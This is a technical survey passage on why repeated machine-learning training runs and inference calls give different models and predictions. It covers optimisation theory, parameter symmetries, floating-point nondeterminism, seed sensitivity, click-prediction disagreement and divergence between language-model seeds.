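Non-smooth losses have kinks, where the slope jumps. The simplest example is $|w|$, whose slope is −1 to the left of zero and +1 to the right. If one run is at 0.000001 and another is at −0.000001, one step with step size 0.01 moves the first to about −0.01 and the second to about 0.01, so the gap between them grows from 0.000002 to about 0.02. This is why the rate for random errors in non-smooth problems does not depend on the size of the error, $\delta$, because even a tiny error can put two runs on opposite sides of a kink.

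The rate $1/(T\varepsilon^2)$ comes from adding up how far the runs can separate at each step. With many parameters, the runs can meet a new kink in a new direction at every step. Each step of size $\eta$ can then add about $\eta^2$ to the squared distance between them, for a total of about $T\eta^2$ over $T$ steps. The standard guarantee of accuracy $\varepsilon$ requires $\eta T$ to be about $1/\varepsilon$, so $\eta$ is about $1/(\varepsilon T)$. Substituting this into $T\eta^2$ gives about $1/(T\varepsilon^2)$.

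For an accuracy of 0.01, the usual choice is $1/\varepsilon^2$ = 10,000 steps of size 0.01, and the squared distance between the runs can then reach 10,000 × 0.01² = 1. In the theorem's scaling, the whole region of possible solutions has a size of order 1, so the runs can end about as far apart as the problem allows. Reducing the squared distance to 0.01 takes about a million steps of size 0.0001, which is 100 times as much computation for the same guaranteed accuracy.

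Computing each gradient from the full training set doesn't improve reproducibility. When the loss is an average over $m$ training examples, a full gradient takes $m$ times as much computation as a gradient from one example, so the same amount of computation allows fewer steps. For non-smooth losses with rounding errors, Ahn and colleagues show that stochastic gradient descent, which uses one randomly chosen example per step, attains the best possible rate. For the same amount of computation, the first term of the deviation is $m$ times larger for full-batch gradient descent, so stochastic gradient descent is more reproducible here despite its added randomness.

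These results apply only loosely to neural networks. The lower bounds still hold, since non-convex problems include the convex ones, but the guarantees that small steps keep runs close together do not extend to non-convex problems. A deviation of $\delta^2$ also doesn't help much when a new seed draws entirely new starting weights, because $\delta$ is then large.

### Speed and reproducibility

The non-smooth case suggests that reproducibility always requires extra computing time. Ahn and colleagues conjectured that this is also true of smooth problems, where good reproducibility would require about $1/\varepsilon$ steps, as many as ordinary gradient descent needs. Accelerated gradient descent, which carries some momentum from one step to the next, needs only about $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon=0.0001$ that is 100 steps instead of 10,000, ignoring constants. But earlier work had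 found that the accelerated method is unstable, and that a difference $\delta$ between starting points can grow to a deviation of order $\delta^2e^{1/\sqrt\varepsilon}$.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Guarantees for Algorithmic Reproducibility and Gradient Complexity in Convex Optimization*, found a way round this. They add a small penalty for moving away from the starting point $w_0$ and minimise

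$$F(w)+\frac r2\|w-w_0\|^2,\qquad r=\frac{\varepsilon}{D_0^2},$$

where $D_0$ is an upper limit on the distance from the start to a best solution. At that solution the penalty is at most $\varepsilon/2$, so minimising the penalised loss costs at most $\varepsilon/2$ in the original loss. The penalty also makes the problem strongly convex, which gives it a single solution. If two starting points are $\delta$ apart, the two penalised solutions are at most $\delta$ apart. The accelerated method can then solve each problem accurately enough to land within $\delta/2$ of its solution. The final results are at most $\delta/2+\delta+\delta/2=2\delta$ apart, a deviation of $4\delta^2$, after about $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$ steps (times a logarithmic factor).

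So for different starting points, a developer can have nearly the best speed and the best reproducibility together. Zhang and colleagues say that this disproves the conjecture, but Ahn and colleagues made it while discussing rounding errors, for which the new method is not quite optimal. Its deviation is of order $\delta^2/\varepsilon^{2.5}$, compared with the optimum of $\delta^2/\varepsilon^2$. At an accuracy of 0.01, that is ten times worse. It also tolerates only smaller rounding errors. Common neural networks are neither smooth nor convex. Zhang and colleagues leave non-smooth problems open, and their argument fails without convexity, because penalised solutions from nearby starting points need not stay close.

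### Exactly the same model from fresh data

Impagliazzo and colleagues define replicability as getting an identical model, not just a similar one, from fresh data and the same seed. Their basic tool is rounding. Suppose the estimates of a disease's rate from two samples are 0.512 and 0.514. The shared seed places a grid of width 0.02 at a random offset, and each run reports the midpoint of the cell its estimate falls into. The reports differ only if a grid line falls between the estimates, which has a probability of 0.002/0.02, or 10%. Reducing that to 1% requires estimates ten times closer together, and hence about 100 times as much data. Impagliazzo and colleagues prove that this $1/\rho^2$ growth in data, where $\rho$ is the probability of failure, is unavoidable for such estimates.

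*Replicable Machine Learning* (Arora and Zhang, 2026) extends the idea to training in general. For strongly convex losses, one can train as usual and then round the parameters, but the guaranteed excess loss grows with the square root of the number of parameters. For other convex losses, their fast method guarantees an excess loss of order $n^{-1/4}$ from $n$ examples, compared with the best possible $n^{-1/2}$. With a million examples, that is about 0.03 instead of 0.001, ignoring constants. Another of their methods attains the best rate even for non-convex losses, but its running time grows exponentially.

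The looser version, which requires only the same label on any given input, is easier to meet. Hopkins and colleagues show how to turn any learning method into one that meets it, except with probability $\rho$, by running the original method about $1/\rho^2$ times. The conversion works even for thresholds on a line.

### Different parameters, same function

The function a neural network computes doesn't depend on the order of the units within a layer. For example, the network $2\,\mathrm{relu}(z)+3\,\mathrm{relu}(-z)$, where $\mathrm{relu}(x)$ equals $x$ when $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise, has two hidden units with input weights (1, −1) and output weights (2, 3). Swapping the units changes these weights to (−1, 1) and (3, 2). The squared distance between the two sets of parameters is 4 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 10, yet both define the same function. The units in a ten-unit layer can be ordered in more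 than 3.6 million ways.

Rescaling gives infinitely many more parameter settings that compute the same function. Since $\mathrm{relu}(bz)=b\,\mathrm{relu}(z)$ for positive $b$, the output of the network $a\cdot\mathrm{relu}(b\cdot z)$ depends on $a$ and $b$ only through their product. The settings $(a,b)=(1,1)$ and $(0.01,100)$ both return $\mathrm{relu}(z)$, although they are about 99 apart in parameter space.

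Parameters can also be close while predictions are not. The settings (100, 1) and (100, 1.01) are only 0.01 apart, but their outputs are 100 and 101 at $z=1$, and differ by 10 at $z=10$. This is because a change in $b$ is multiplied by $a$ and by the input, so the output's Lipschitz constant with respect to the parameters is at least 100 at $z=1$.

| Two settings of $(a,b)$ | Distance between parameters | Difference in output at $z=1$ |
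|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) and (0.01, 100) | 99 | 0 |
| (100, 1) and (100, 1.01) | 0.01 | 1 |

The parameter distance needed for a given change in output also depends on which of several equivalent settings training finds. The setting (10, 10) defines the same function as (100, 1), but changing its output at $z=1$ from 100 to 101 requires moving the parameters by at least 0.07, seven times as far as in the table. A fixed tolerance on parameter distance therefore allows different amounts of disagreement for two networks that compute the same function.

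This is a serious weakness of parameter distance as a measure for neural networks, and the bounds by Eaton and colleagues avoid it. Two networks may be far apart only because one is a reordered or rescaled version of the other. Even when the distance is small, it implies similar predictions only if the Lipschitz constant is also small.

### Matching the units of two networks

Researchers have tried to remove the accidental part of the distance by reordering one network's units to match the other's. They usually check the result by measuring the loss along the straight line between the two sets of weights. The settings (1, 1) and (0.01, 100) give identical functions, but their midpoint is (0.505, 50.5), whose product is about 25.5. The output there is about 25 times too large, so the loss rises sharply between the ends. Two networks are linearly connected if the loss stays flat along the line.

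Networks that share the early part of their training are often linearly connected without any reordering. Entezari and colleagues conjectured that a suitable reordering would also linearly connect networks trained from different starting weights. *Git Re-Basin* (2022) presents three algorithms that search for such a reordering, and reports connecting large image-recognition networks in seconds to minutes with no rise in loss. According to *Mode Combinability* (2023), these demonstrations used layer normalisation and networks 16 or 32 times wider than the regular baseline; Jordan and colleagues then extended the results to networks with another kind of normalisation or none.

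The method worked less well on narrow networks. *Git Re-Basin* concludes that reordering is a necessary part of the explanation but not all of it, and mentions rescaling across layers as another symmetry to study. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that, for a simplified family of networks without relu or any similar step between layers, reordering is enough to connect all settings with the lowest loss, though not necessarily by straight lines.

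Some networks can be linearly connected without matching. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) describes an architecture that achieves this by fixing some of each unit's weights so that units are no longer interchangeable. It also cites a 2026 finding that networks tend to connect without matching as they get wider, because a network with averaged weights behaves increasingly like an ensemble, a model that averages predictions.

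A flat line shows only that the loss stays the same, and two models with equal loss can still disagree. But if the network at the midpoint outputs the average of the two predictions, as it would under the ensemble explanation, then by the midpoint identity its squared loss is $D/4$ lower than the mean loss of the two ends. A flat line would then mean that the predictions agree, and the size of a dip in the middle would measure how much they differ. This inference fails for narrower networks, where averaging weights is not the same as averaging predictions.

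### The same weights, different answers

Models with exactly equal parameters define the same function, but their predictions can still differ because computers only approximate that function. Computers store most numbers with limited precision and round after each operation, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li et al., 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, a 16-bit format that is standard for running language models. Near 1, neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.0078 apart. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is just large enough for the total to round up to 1.0078. Adding 1 to 0.0016 first gives 1 after rounding, and then adding 0.0027 also rounds to 1.

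A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Under greedy decoding, it always takes the token with the highest score, so there are no random draws. But companies process many users' requests together in a batch, and the order in which the software adds numbers depends on the batch size. The batch size changes with the load on the server, and Willison (2025) quotes an analysis by the company Thinking Machines Lab that identifies this variation as the main reason why nearly all language-model services give varying answers. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) also lists differences in software settings and type of graphics chip as causes.

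A tiny rounding difference can change which token a model chooses when the top two are nearly tied, just as a small change in probability can change a classification near the decision threshold. *MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) compared the outputs of five models at different batch sizes. At 0.3% to 1.3% of steps, changing the batch size changed the chosen token even though the preceding text was the same. A rate of 0.5% means one change every 200 tokens on average.

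Changing one token often alters the rest of the answer, because the model conditions each new token on those before it. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again under realistic load, generating 512 tokens for each. The two outputs for a request typically matched for the first few hundred tokens, but after the first difference, most pairs diverged almost immediately.

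Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding in 12 set-ups that varied the type and number of graphics chips and the batch size. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, more than 90% of the answers from one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model differed somewhere between set-ups, even though its weights were identical. Its accuracy varied little, with a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point. On AIME'24, a harder set, the standard deviation was 9 points, but the set has only 30 problems, so a single answer changes accuracy by more than 3 points. In the 32-bit format FP32, about 2% of the MATH500 answers differed.

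Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, isolated the effect of batch size. They compared a small model's top token at each of 32,640 steps when it processed texts one at a time and in batches of 32. The top token differed at 320 steps in BF16, at 45 in a more precise 16-bit format and at none in FP32. Repeating the run with the same batch size changed nothing in any format, so the differences came from the order of the sums, not from chance. In another test, the differences vanished at a text length of 512 tokens, apparently because the software happened to add in the same order for every batch size. A developer who tested only at that length would wrongly conclude that the model was deterministic.

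Identical answers are possible, but getting them takes more memory or computing time. FP32 roughly doubles memory use and running time. Making the software add numbers in the same order for every batch size cut the throughput of Gond and colleagues' test system by 56%. Chu and colleagues instead recheck only the steps where the two leading tokens are close, which was about 19% of steps for one 8-billion-parameter model, and obtained identical outputs in their tests. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty changed the weights by training a small model to separate its two leading tokens more clearly. The share of answers to school mathematics problems that changed with batch size fell from 54% to 38%, but accuracy also fell, from 36% to 33%.

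## Why do identical training setups end in different models?

Two runs of the same code on the same data end in different models because training amplifies small differences between them. Rounding can introduce such a difference, since it affects training as well as finished models, and a change in one training step alters every later step. In neural networks the amplification is so strong that the size of the original difference hardly matters.

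### What varies between runs

Besides the starting weights and the order of the examples, a new seed usually changes which units dropout turns off and how data augmentation randomly crops or flips images to vary the training examples. Training runs can differ even with the same seed. If several machines train one model together and each applies its updates as soon as they are ready, the order of the updates depends on which machine finishes first. Graphics chips may also add the same numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding.

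Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, measured the effect of each source of nondeterminism separately. For each source, they trained a 14-layer CIFAR-10 image classifier 100 times, varying only that source. The models reached about 90% accuracy.

| What varies | Standard deviation of accuracy (percentage points) | Average disagreement between two runs |
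|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Data order | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Augmentation | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Rounding on graphics chips | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All four | 0.26 | 10.7% |
| Last binary digit of one starting weight | 0.21 | 10.6% |

All four sources combined had no more effect than any one of them alone. In one test, the variation in rounding changed the output of a single operation by only 0.003%, but over a whole run it changed about as many predictions as new starting weights did. Developers can't control this variation with a seed. They can switch it off, but that slows training by about 15%.

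At this accuracy the maximum disagreement is 20%, so any two of these runs must have had nearly half their errors in common.

### One weight, changed in its last digit

In the experiment behind the last row of the table, Summers and Dinneen looked for the smallest change with the same effect. They moved one weight in the first layer to the next number that the computer can represent, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313, and kept everything else identical, including the rounding.

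After one epoch (a full pass through the training data), the accuracy of the changed model differed from the original's by 0.18 percentage points. The difference was 2.33 points after two epochs and 10.42 after three. By the end of training, after 500 epochs, the accuracies were nearly equal, at 90.0% and 90.12%. Yet across 100 runs, each with a change to a randomly chosen weight, the predictions of two models still differed on 10.6% of test images on average.

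The result held for a larger image classifier on ImageNet, where disagreement was 20.6% after the one-digit change and 20.7% with all sources of randomness. In a small language model, the figures were 17.7% and 17.4% of predicted words. The effect was weaker on MNIST, an easy collection of handwritten digits, at 0.30% and 0.56%. Network width mattered more than the source of randomness. Disagreement fell from 41% in the narrowest version of the 14-layer network to 4% in the widest. But the wider versions were also more accurate, which limits how much they can disagree, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of width.

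These results explain why the sources in the table have such similar effects. Any source that changes the weights at all triggers the same amplification, which alone accounts for nearly all of the disagreement in most of these networks.

### How a small difference can grow

A model with two weights shows one way this can happen. Suppose the input $z$ is 1 or −1, equally often, and the correct output is always equal to the input. The model outputs $abz$. Half its squared error is $\tfrac12(ab-1)^2$, so every setting with $ab=1$ is perfect. One step of gradient descent with step size 0.1 changes the weights to

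$$a+0.1\,(1-ab)\,b \qquad\text{and}\qquad b+0.1\,(1-ab)\,a.$$

If both weights start at 0.000001, their product is nearly zero and each step increases both by about 10%. If both start at −0.000001, they become more negative at the same rate. After 200 steps the first run is at (1, 1) and the second is at (−1, −1), although they started less than 0.000003 apart.

These two runs still compute the same function because the two minus signs cancel. With a relu step in the middle, the output is $a\cdot\mathrm{relu}(bz)$, and the same two starting points lead to different functions. The first run learns to output 1 for an input of 1 but outputs 0 for −1, while the second correctly outputs −1 for −1 but outputs 0 for 1. Both have a mean squared error of 0.5, the lowest this model can reach, yet their predictions differ on both inputs.

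None of this can happen when the model has a single weight $w$ and outputs $wz$. Half the squared error is then $\tfrac12(w-1)^2$, and each step shrinks the distance between any two runs by 10%. This loss is strictly convex, meaning its curve is convex and has no straight segments, so it can have only one optimum. If it had two, the point halfway between them would have a lower loss than either.

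In *Synthesizing Irreproducibility in Deep Networks*, Snapp and Shamir (2021) found similar behaviour in models almost as small. They generated examples with 32 yes-or-no features and drew each label with a probability given by a linear rule. Both models in each pair trained on the same set of about 67 million examples. With one hidden unit, no relu and different starting weights, some pairs ended with nearly the same weights and others with weights of opposite sign. The typical difference between a pair's predictions was on the order of 0.01% of the true probability. Adding a relu raised this difference to about 1%.

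Predictions differed between runs far more for a model with two ReLU units than for a linear model, even when the runs had the same starting weights and the examples changed order only within batches of 32. Each kind of model had about the same average loss regardless of starting weights and data order.

Linear models have a single optimum, but they can still give different predictions if they approach it from different directions and stop before reaching it. This happened when Snapp and Shamir shuffled the data heavily. The differences between their linear models shrank as training continued, whereas those between their non-linear models shrank only slightly. Summers and Dinneen found 5.5% disagreement between linear image classifiers with all sources of randomness switched on, but changing only the last digit of a weight altered no predictions. Randomness throughout training can therefore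 keep two linear models different, but training does not amplify a tiny initial difference between them.

### When training is most sensitive

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) tested how the effect of a small change to a network's weights depends on when in training it is made. They trained a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10 up to a chosen point, copied it and slightly changed the copy's weights. They then trained both networks to the end with the same batches, the same augmentation and no variation in rounding, so any difference between the final networks came from that one change.

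They compared the final networks mainly by their loss barrier. This is the most that the training loss rises along the straight line between two sets of weights, $w$ and $w'$, above the level expected from the losses at the two ends:

$$\sup_{0<\alpha<1}\big[L(\alpha w+(1-\alpha)w')-\alpha L(w)-(1-\alpha)L(w')\big].$$

Linearly connected networks have a barrier of practically zero. A high barrier means the two runs have settled in separate valleys of the loss. If the loss is convex, there is never a barrier.

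Changing a single weight at the start was enough to produce a high barrier. Equally small changes made 0.5% of the way through training had far less effect. Halfway through, only very large changes, about 10% of the scale of the starting weights, produced any barrier. Wider and shallower networks were more stable, as were runs that raised the step size more slowly at the beginning. Combining these changes helped further but did not remove the sensitivity at the start.

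Summers and Dinneen kept their runs identical for the first 50 of 500 epochs and only then introduced randomness. The final accuracies varied nearly as much as when the runs differed from the start. This seems to conflict with the result from Kwok and colleagues, but they disturbed each network only once, whereas Summers and Dinneen's noise continued until the end of training. A partly trained network can be insensitive to one tiny change and still drift under thousands of random steps. The experiments also used different measures, and networks without a barrier between them can still give different answers on individual examples.

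The two-weight model only partly explains this sensitivity. In the model, the gap between two runs grows exponentially near the starting point. But Kwok and colleagues found that neither the distance between the weights nor the barrier grew exponentially over training, and they leave open what determines the actual rate.

### Different functions or reordered units?

Two networks can have a barrier between them even if they compute the same function, because one may be a reordered or rescaled copy of the other. Kwok and colleagues tried reordering the units of one copy to match the other's as closely as possible, but the barriers did not fall. The same matching method had lowered barriers at least somewhat in earlier studies of networks with different starting weights. It should work no worse on copies that began with their units in the same order, so Kwok and colleagues think reordering is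 unlikely to explain the barriers, though they can't rule out that a better method would lower them.

They also found that copies with higher barriers between them differed more in the outputs of their internal layers. In most of their image experiments, averaging the outputs of two copies raised accuracy more when the copies differed more, whereas averaging two identical functions would change nothing. The disagreement Summers and Dinneen measured is more direct evidence that copies compute different functions, because reordering or rescaling units cannot change a prediction.

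For image networks, barriers rose with the distance between the final weights. In language models that had gone through general training and then fine-tuning on a specific task, Kwok and colleagues found little or no correlation between barrier height and distance. This is another reason to distrust parameter distance as a measure of similarity, since two fine-tuned language models can be far apart in their weights without a high barrier between them, or close together with one. Longer general training also didn't always make fine-tuning more stable. On two of the language tasks, the version of the model with the most general training had the highest barriers.

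### How long the starting weights matter

The overall size of the starting weights can also have a lasting effect. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained 9-layer image networks from starting weights of 25 sizes, with ten seeds for each size. Under stochastic gradient descent with small steps and batches of 128, average test accuracy ranged from 85.0% for the smallest starting weights to 58.6% for the largest, though all of these networks fitted more than 99.5% of the training examples. Training for 5,000 epochs instead of 300 left the spread almost unchanged.

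In the two-weight model without relu, the final weights can depend on the starting weights even when the model fits the data, because gradient descent with very small steps keeps $a^2-b^2$ constant. A run from (1, 0) ends near (1.27, 0.79), and a run from (3, 0) ends near (3.02, 0.33). In both cases $ab=1$, so the error is zero and further training doesn't change the weights.

Weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at every step, gradually removes the difference $a^2-b^2$. With decay strength $\lambda$, the difference is multiplied by $e^{-2\lambda t}$, where $t$ is the sum of all step sizes so far. When $\lambda t$ reaches 0.94, 15% of the difference remains, and at 4.7 less than 0.01% does. The image networks behaved similarly. With batches of 128, the spread in accuracy was still 17.4 points at a $\lambda t$ of 0.94 but below 1 point at 4.7.

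Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight, reduced the spread to 4.3 points without weight decay. A standard recipe with larger steps, weight decay and augmentation removed the spread and gave the highest accuracy in the study, 94.2%.

However, Das and colleagues measured average accuracy, not individual predictions. When Summers and Dinneen trained with a similar standard recipe and varied only the random draw of the starting weights, their runs still disagreed on more than 10% of images. Good training can therefore remove the effect of the weights' overall size while the seed still affects individual predictions.

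### Starting weights and data order in language models

Few groups can afford to train a large language model many times, so the evidence on whether starting weights or data order matters more comes from small models. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, averaged the outputs of several language models trained on the same text, which lowers the loss when the models make different errors. Varying either the starting weights or the data order alone gave most of the benefit of varying both. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports that the two equally influenced how models handled unfamiliar kinds of input, but that neither affected accuracy on familiar ones.

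*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) suggests that data order may matter slightly more than starting weights. The comparison relies on PolyPythias, a public collection of language models that repeat the training of an earlier model, Pythia, with different seeds. Some of the 160-million-parameter versions were meant to differ from the original only in their starting weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) inspected the saved weights and found that these versions had trained from the original's starting weights. The comparison therefore cannot show how much starting weights matter.

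The faulty versions were an accidental repeat of the one-digit experiment. They had the same starting weights and data order as the original. The main difference was that Adam's running averages of past gradients still included one gradient from the discarded weights. After 143,000 steps, their weights were about as far from the original's as those of models trained with a different data order.

Tang and colleagues also repeated the original run with the same starting weights, data order and training software version, but on 8 GPUs instead of 32. They then tested how well a preference for an animal passes from one model to another when the second is trained on number sequences generated by the first. The preference passed between the original and the repeat only about as well as between models trained with different data orders.

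In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) studied how the two sources combine. They trained 278 small language models on artificial statements about the positions of cities, varying only the seed, and then fine-tuned each on a new task. The losses before fine-tuning were all within a 5% band, but accuracy on city combinations absent from the fine-tuning data ranged from 7% to 50%.

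One experiment tested whether good runs succeeded because of lucky starting weights or a lucky data order. It used ten seeds and trained a model for every pairing of one seed's starting weights with another's data order. A seed's original score predicted neither how its starting weights did with other data orders nor how its data order did with other starting weights. The best of the ten seeds averaged only 15% and 18% in these new pairings, so its success depended on the particular combination of starting weights and data order.

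## How large are the differences in predictions in practice?

Two runs of a click-prediction network often differ by 10% to 40% in the click rate they predict for the same advertisement. Two runs of a language model also assign different probabilities to the next word. This difference shrinks as language models grow, but more slowly than their excess loss, and it is still measurable at nearly 10 billion parameters.

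### Comparing two click predictions

Advertising systems predict how likely a user is to click on each advertisement. Most of these probabilities are small, so a yes-or-no label would be "no" almost everywhere, and Shamir and colleagues compare the probabilities themselves. If two models give example $t$ the click probabilities $p_{t,1}$ and $p_{t,2}$, their prediction difference over $T$ examples is

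$$\mathrm{PD}=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}|p_{t,1}-p_{t,2}|.$$

Relative PD divides each gap by the average of the two predictions:

$$\mathrm{PD}_{\text{rel}}=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{|p_{t,1}-p_{t,2}|}{\tfrac12(p_{t,1}+p_{t,2})}.$$

| Advertisement | Model 1 | Model 2 | Gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0% | 1.4% | 0.4 points | 33% |
| B | 20% | 22% | 2 points | 9.5% |
| Average | | | 1.2 points (PD) | 21% (relative PD) |

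Advertisement A has the smaller absolute gap but the larger relative gap, and the relative gap matters more in an auction. If A's advertiser offers $10 per click, showing A is worth 10 cents on average according to model 1 and 14 cents according to model 2. A rival advertisement worth 12 cents therefore beats A under model 1 but loses to it under model 2.

Such gaps barely affect the average loss. If an advertisement has a true click rate of 2% and two models predict 1.88% and 2.12%, the relative gap is 12%, but each model's expected logarithmic loss is only about 0.04% above the lowest possible value.

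### Forty runs on public data, two on Google's

Shamir and colleagues first tested this on public click records from the advertising company Criteo, training 40 networks for each setting. When they compare more than two models, they measure how far each prediction is from the group's average. Networks with relu units had a relative PD of 36.3%. If two models differed by that much and their average prediction was 2%, one would predict about 1.6% and the other about 2.4%.

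They also measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen clicked advertisement above a randomly chosen unclicked one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Replacing relu with a smoother function, SmeLU, lowered relative PD to 22.5% and raised the average AUC from 0.781 to 0.787. Relu networks still had a relative PD above 20% when they shared starting weights or when the data were not shuffled. This fits the finding by Summers and Dinneen that one source of randomness is enough to make runs diverge.

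However, the relu models behind the 36.3% figure were not equally good. Their AUC had a standard deviation of 0.0144, nearly 2% of the average. *On the Factory Floor* (2022), a description of Google's model for search advertisements, treats improvements of more than 0.1% in a related ranking measure as significant. A few failed runs could account for much of the variation. For example, two runs with an AUC of about 0.72 and 38 with about 0.784 would produce both the reported average and the reported standard deviation. Failed runs would also raise the PD, because they disagree with all the good ones. Part of SmeLU's advantage could therefore come from having fewer failed runs. Comparing only runs with similar AUC would show how much equally good models disagree.

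The second test used Google's own click records, with hundreds of billions of training examples. Relu networks had a relative PD of 12% to 13%, so even this much data did not make the models' predictions agree. But Shamir and colleagues trained only two models per setting, so their results don't show how much PD varies between pairs. Shamir and Lin (2022) defend this practice in *Real World Large Scale Recommendation Systems Reproducibility and Smooth Activations*, a follow-up on systems in use. In their experience, PD in very large systems settles at roughly the same value for any pair of runs, but they give no figures for the variation.

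### A smoother unit

SmeLU replaces the kink in relu with a curved section, which runs from $-\beta$ to $\beta$:

$$f(x)=\begin{cases}0 & x\le-\beta\\[2pt] \dfrac{(x+\beta)^2}{4\beta} & -\beta\le x\le\beta\\[4pt] x & x\ge\beta.\end{cases}$$

The slope of the curved section is $(x+\beta)/(2\beta)$, which rises steadily from 0 to 1. The Criteo result above is for $\beta=2.5$.

Suppose a unit receives an input of 0.001 in one run and −0.001 in another. With ReLU, the slope is 1 in the first run and 0 in the second, so gradient descent on this example adjusts the unit's incoming weights only in the first run. With SmeLU and $\beta=1$, the slopes are 0.5005 and 0.4995, so the two runs make almost the same adjustment.

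According to Shamir and Lin, sudden jumps in the gradient can lock some units in one state. Other units then compensate and move towards the nearest optimum. If this happens early in training, it can determine which optimum the run reaches. A different order of examples may lock different units and lead to a different optimum.

To illustrate this, Shamir and Lin plotted the loss of networks with five hidden layers and random weights as one or two inputs varied. The loss had many separate minima for the ReLU networks, and fewer for the SmeLU networks as $\beta$ increased. These plots are indirect evidence, because the inputs vary in them and training changes the weights instead. They are more relevant to recommendation systems than to most networks, because these systems learn a list of numbers for each advertiser, search word and so on, and feed these numbers into the network. The inputs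 are then also parameters, and make up most of the model.

A controlled test on advertising data provides stronger evidence. Shamir and Lin gave small networks identical starting weights and trained them on billions of shuffled examples. The relative prediction difference (PD) was 12% with ReLU and as low as 7% with SmeLU, with slightly better ranking accuracy. Several other smooth activation functions also beat ReLU on both measures at some settings, which suggests that smoothness itself helps.

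As $\beta$ grows, SmeLU becomes nearly linear over the range of inputs the unit receives. The network then behaves more like the linear models in Snapp and Shamir's experiments, whose runs agreed closely. But it also loses the ability to tell likely clicks from unlikely ones, which limits how much smoothing is useful. Shamir and Lin add that smoothing does not make runs agree if they start from very different weights or if the data are shuffled too heavily. The loss still has several valleys, and such runs can end in different ones.

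### Recommendation systems in use

Shamir and Lin give the example of someone who searches for jobs, sees two attractive results and opens one. When the person later repeats the search to find the other, the system returns a different list.

In one of Google's click-prediction systems, single ReLU networks had a relative PD of 17%. Averaging the predictions of three networks lowered it to 12%. A single SmeLU network had a relative PD of 7.5% and was as accurate as the average of the three. In another system, relative PD fell from 20% to 10%. *On the Factory Floor* reports similar figures for search advertising. Relative PD was as high as 20% for deep networks, and averaging three of them lowered it from 17% to 12%. With SmeLU it was less than 10%, and accuracy improved by 0.1%.

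It is less clear how much of this improvement reaches users. In a content recommendation system, SmeLU made recommendations swap places 6% less often, but Shamir and Lin do not report the system's PD. A small difference between two models' predictions can swap items with nearly equal scores, while a large difference may leave the order unchanged if one item is far ahead.

These figures are also averages from a company's internal tests, with no measure of how they vary. They compare models trained on the same records, so they leave out the feedback in live systems, which can drive the predictions of two versions further apart. *On the Factory Floor* reports that, as a result, an experimental model may look better than the current one but lose that gain when engineers retrain it for release.

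### Measuring differences between language models

A click model outputs one probability per example. A language model spreads its probability over tens of thousands of tokens at every step, and researchers usually compare two such distributions by their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If runs $p$ and $q$ assign probabilities $p(s)$ and $q(s)$ to the next token $s$, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_s p(s)\log\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}.$$

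Suppose that after "The sky is", run $p$ gives "blue" and "clear" a probability of 0.5 each, while run $q$ gives them 0.25 and 0.75. With logarithms to base 2, the divergence is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.58 = 0.21 bits. This is the average extra loss from using $q$ instead of $p$ to predict tokens drawn from $p$. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

Much of the evidence comes from the repeated Pythia runs that van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) describe in *PolyPythias*. They released nine new runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, which makes ten seeds per size with the original models. Each run takes 143,000 steps through the same collection of English text, with its own starting weights and its own arrangement of the text into batches. (The faulty runs that Tang and colleagues found belong to a separate set.)

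### More alike, then less alike

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared five of these seeds at each size. They computed the KL divergence between runs on 4,662 tokens of held-out text and repeated this throughout training. The runs went through four phases:

| Training steps | Similarity between runs | What the models have learned |
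|---|---|---|
| Up to about 16 | hardly changes | almost nothing; all tokens are about equally likely |
| 16 to 256 | rises sharply | how common each token is, regardless of context |
| 256 to 2,000 | falls sharply | first use of the preceding words |
| From 2,000 | rises slowly, faster in larger models | better use of earlier parts of a long text |

The loss fell throughout, even in the third phase, when the runs grew apart. This is possible because the loss measures how far each run is from the true distribution of text, not how far apart the runs are. At step 256, all the runs predict roughly the same word frequencies, so they agree closely even though they are poor models of language. The stacks of useless models in Eaton and colleagues' example agree for the same reason. After step 256, the runs improve in different ways.

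The smallest models never became much more alike again, and ended training with about the same divergence as they had at the start. That starting divergence was fairly low, because untrained models all give nearly equal probabilities to every token. Even so, after 143,000 steps of training on the same text, these models did not make the same predictions.

Agreement also varied widely between tokens, which the averages don't show. Runs agreed well on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of". They agreed less on nouns, adjectives and verbs, and their predictions for rare tokens differed more after training than before it. Because function words are also frequent, Fehlauer and colleagues fitted a regression that included both frequency and word type, and it supported the same conclusions. In their list of example tokens, the divergence ranged from 0.01 for a word ending that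 was easy to predict from context to 2.9 for a fragment in capital letters, with middle values of about 0.41.

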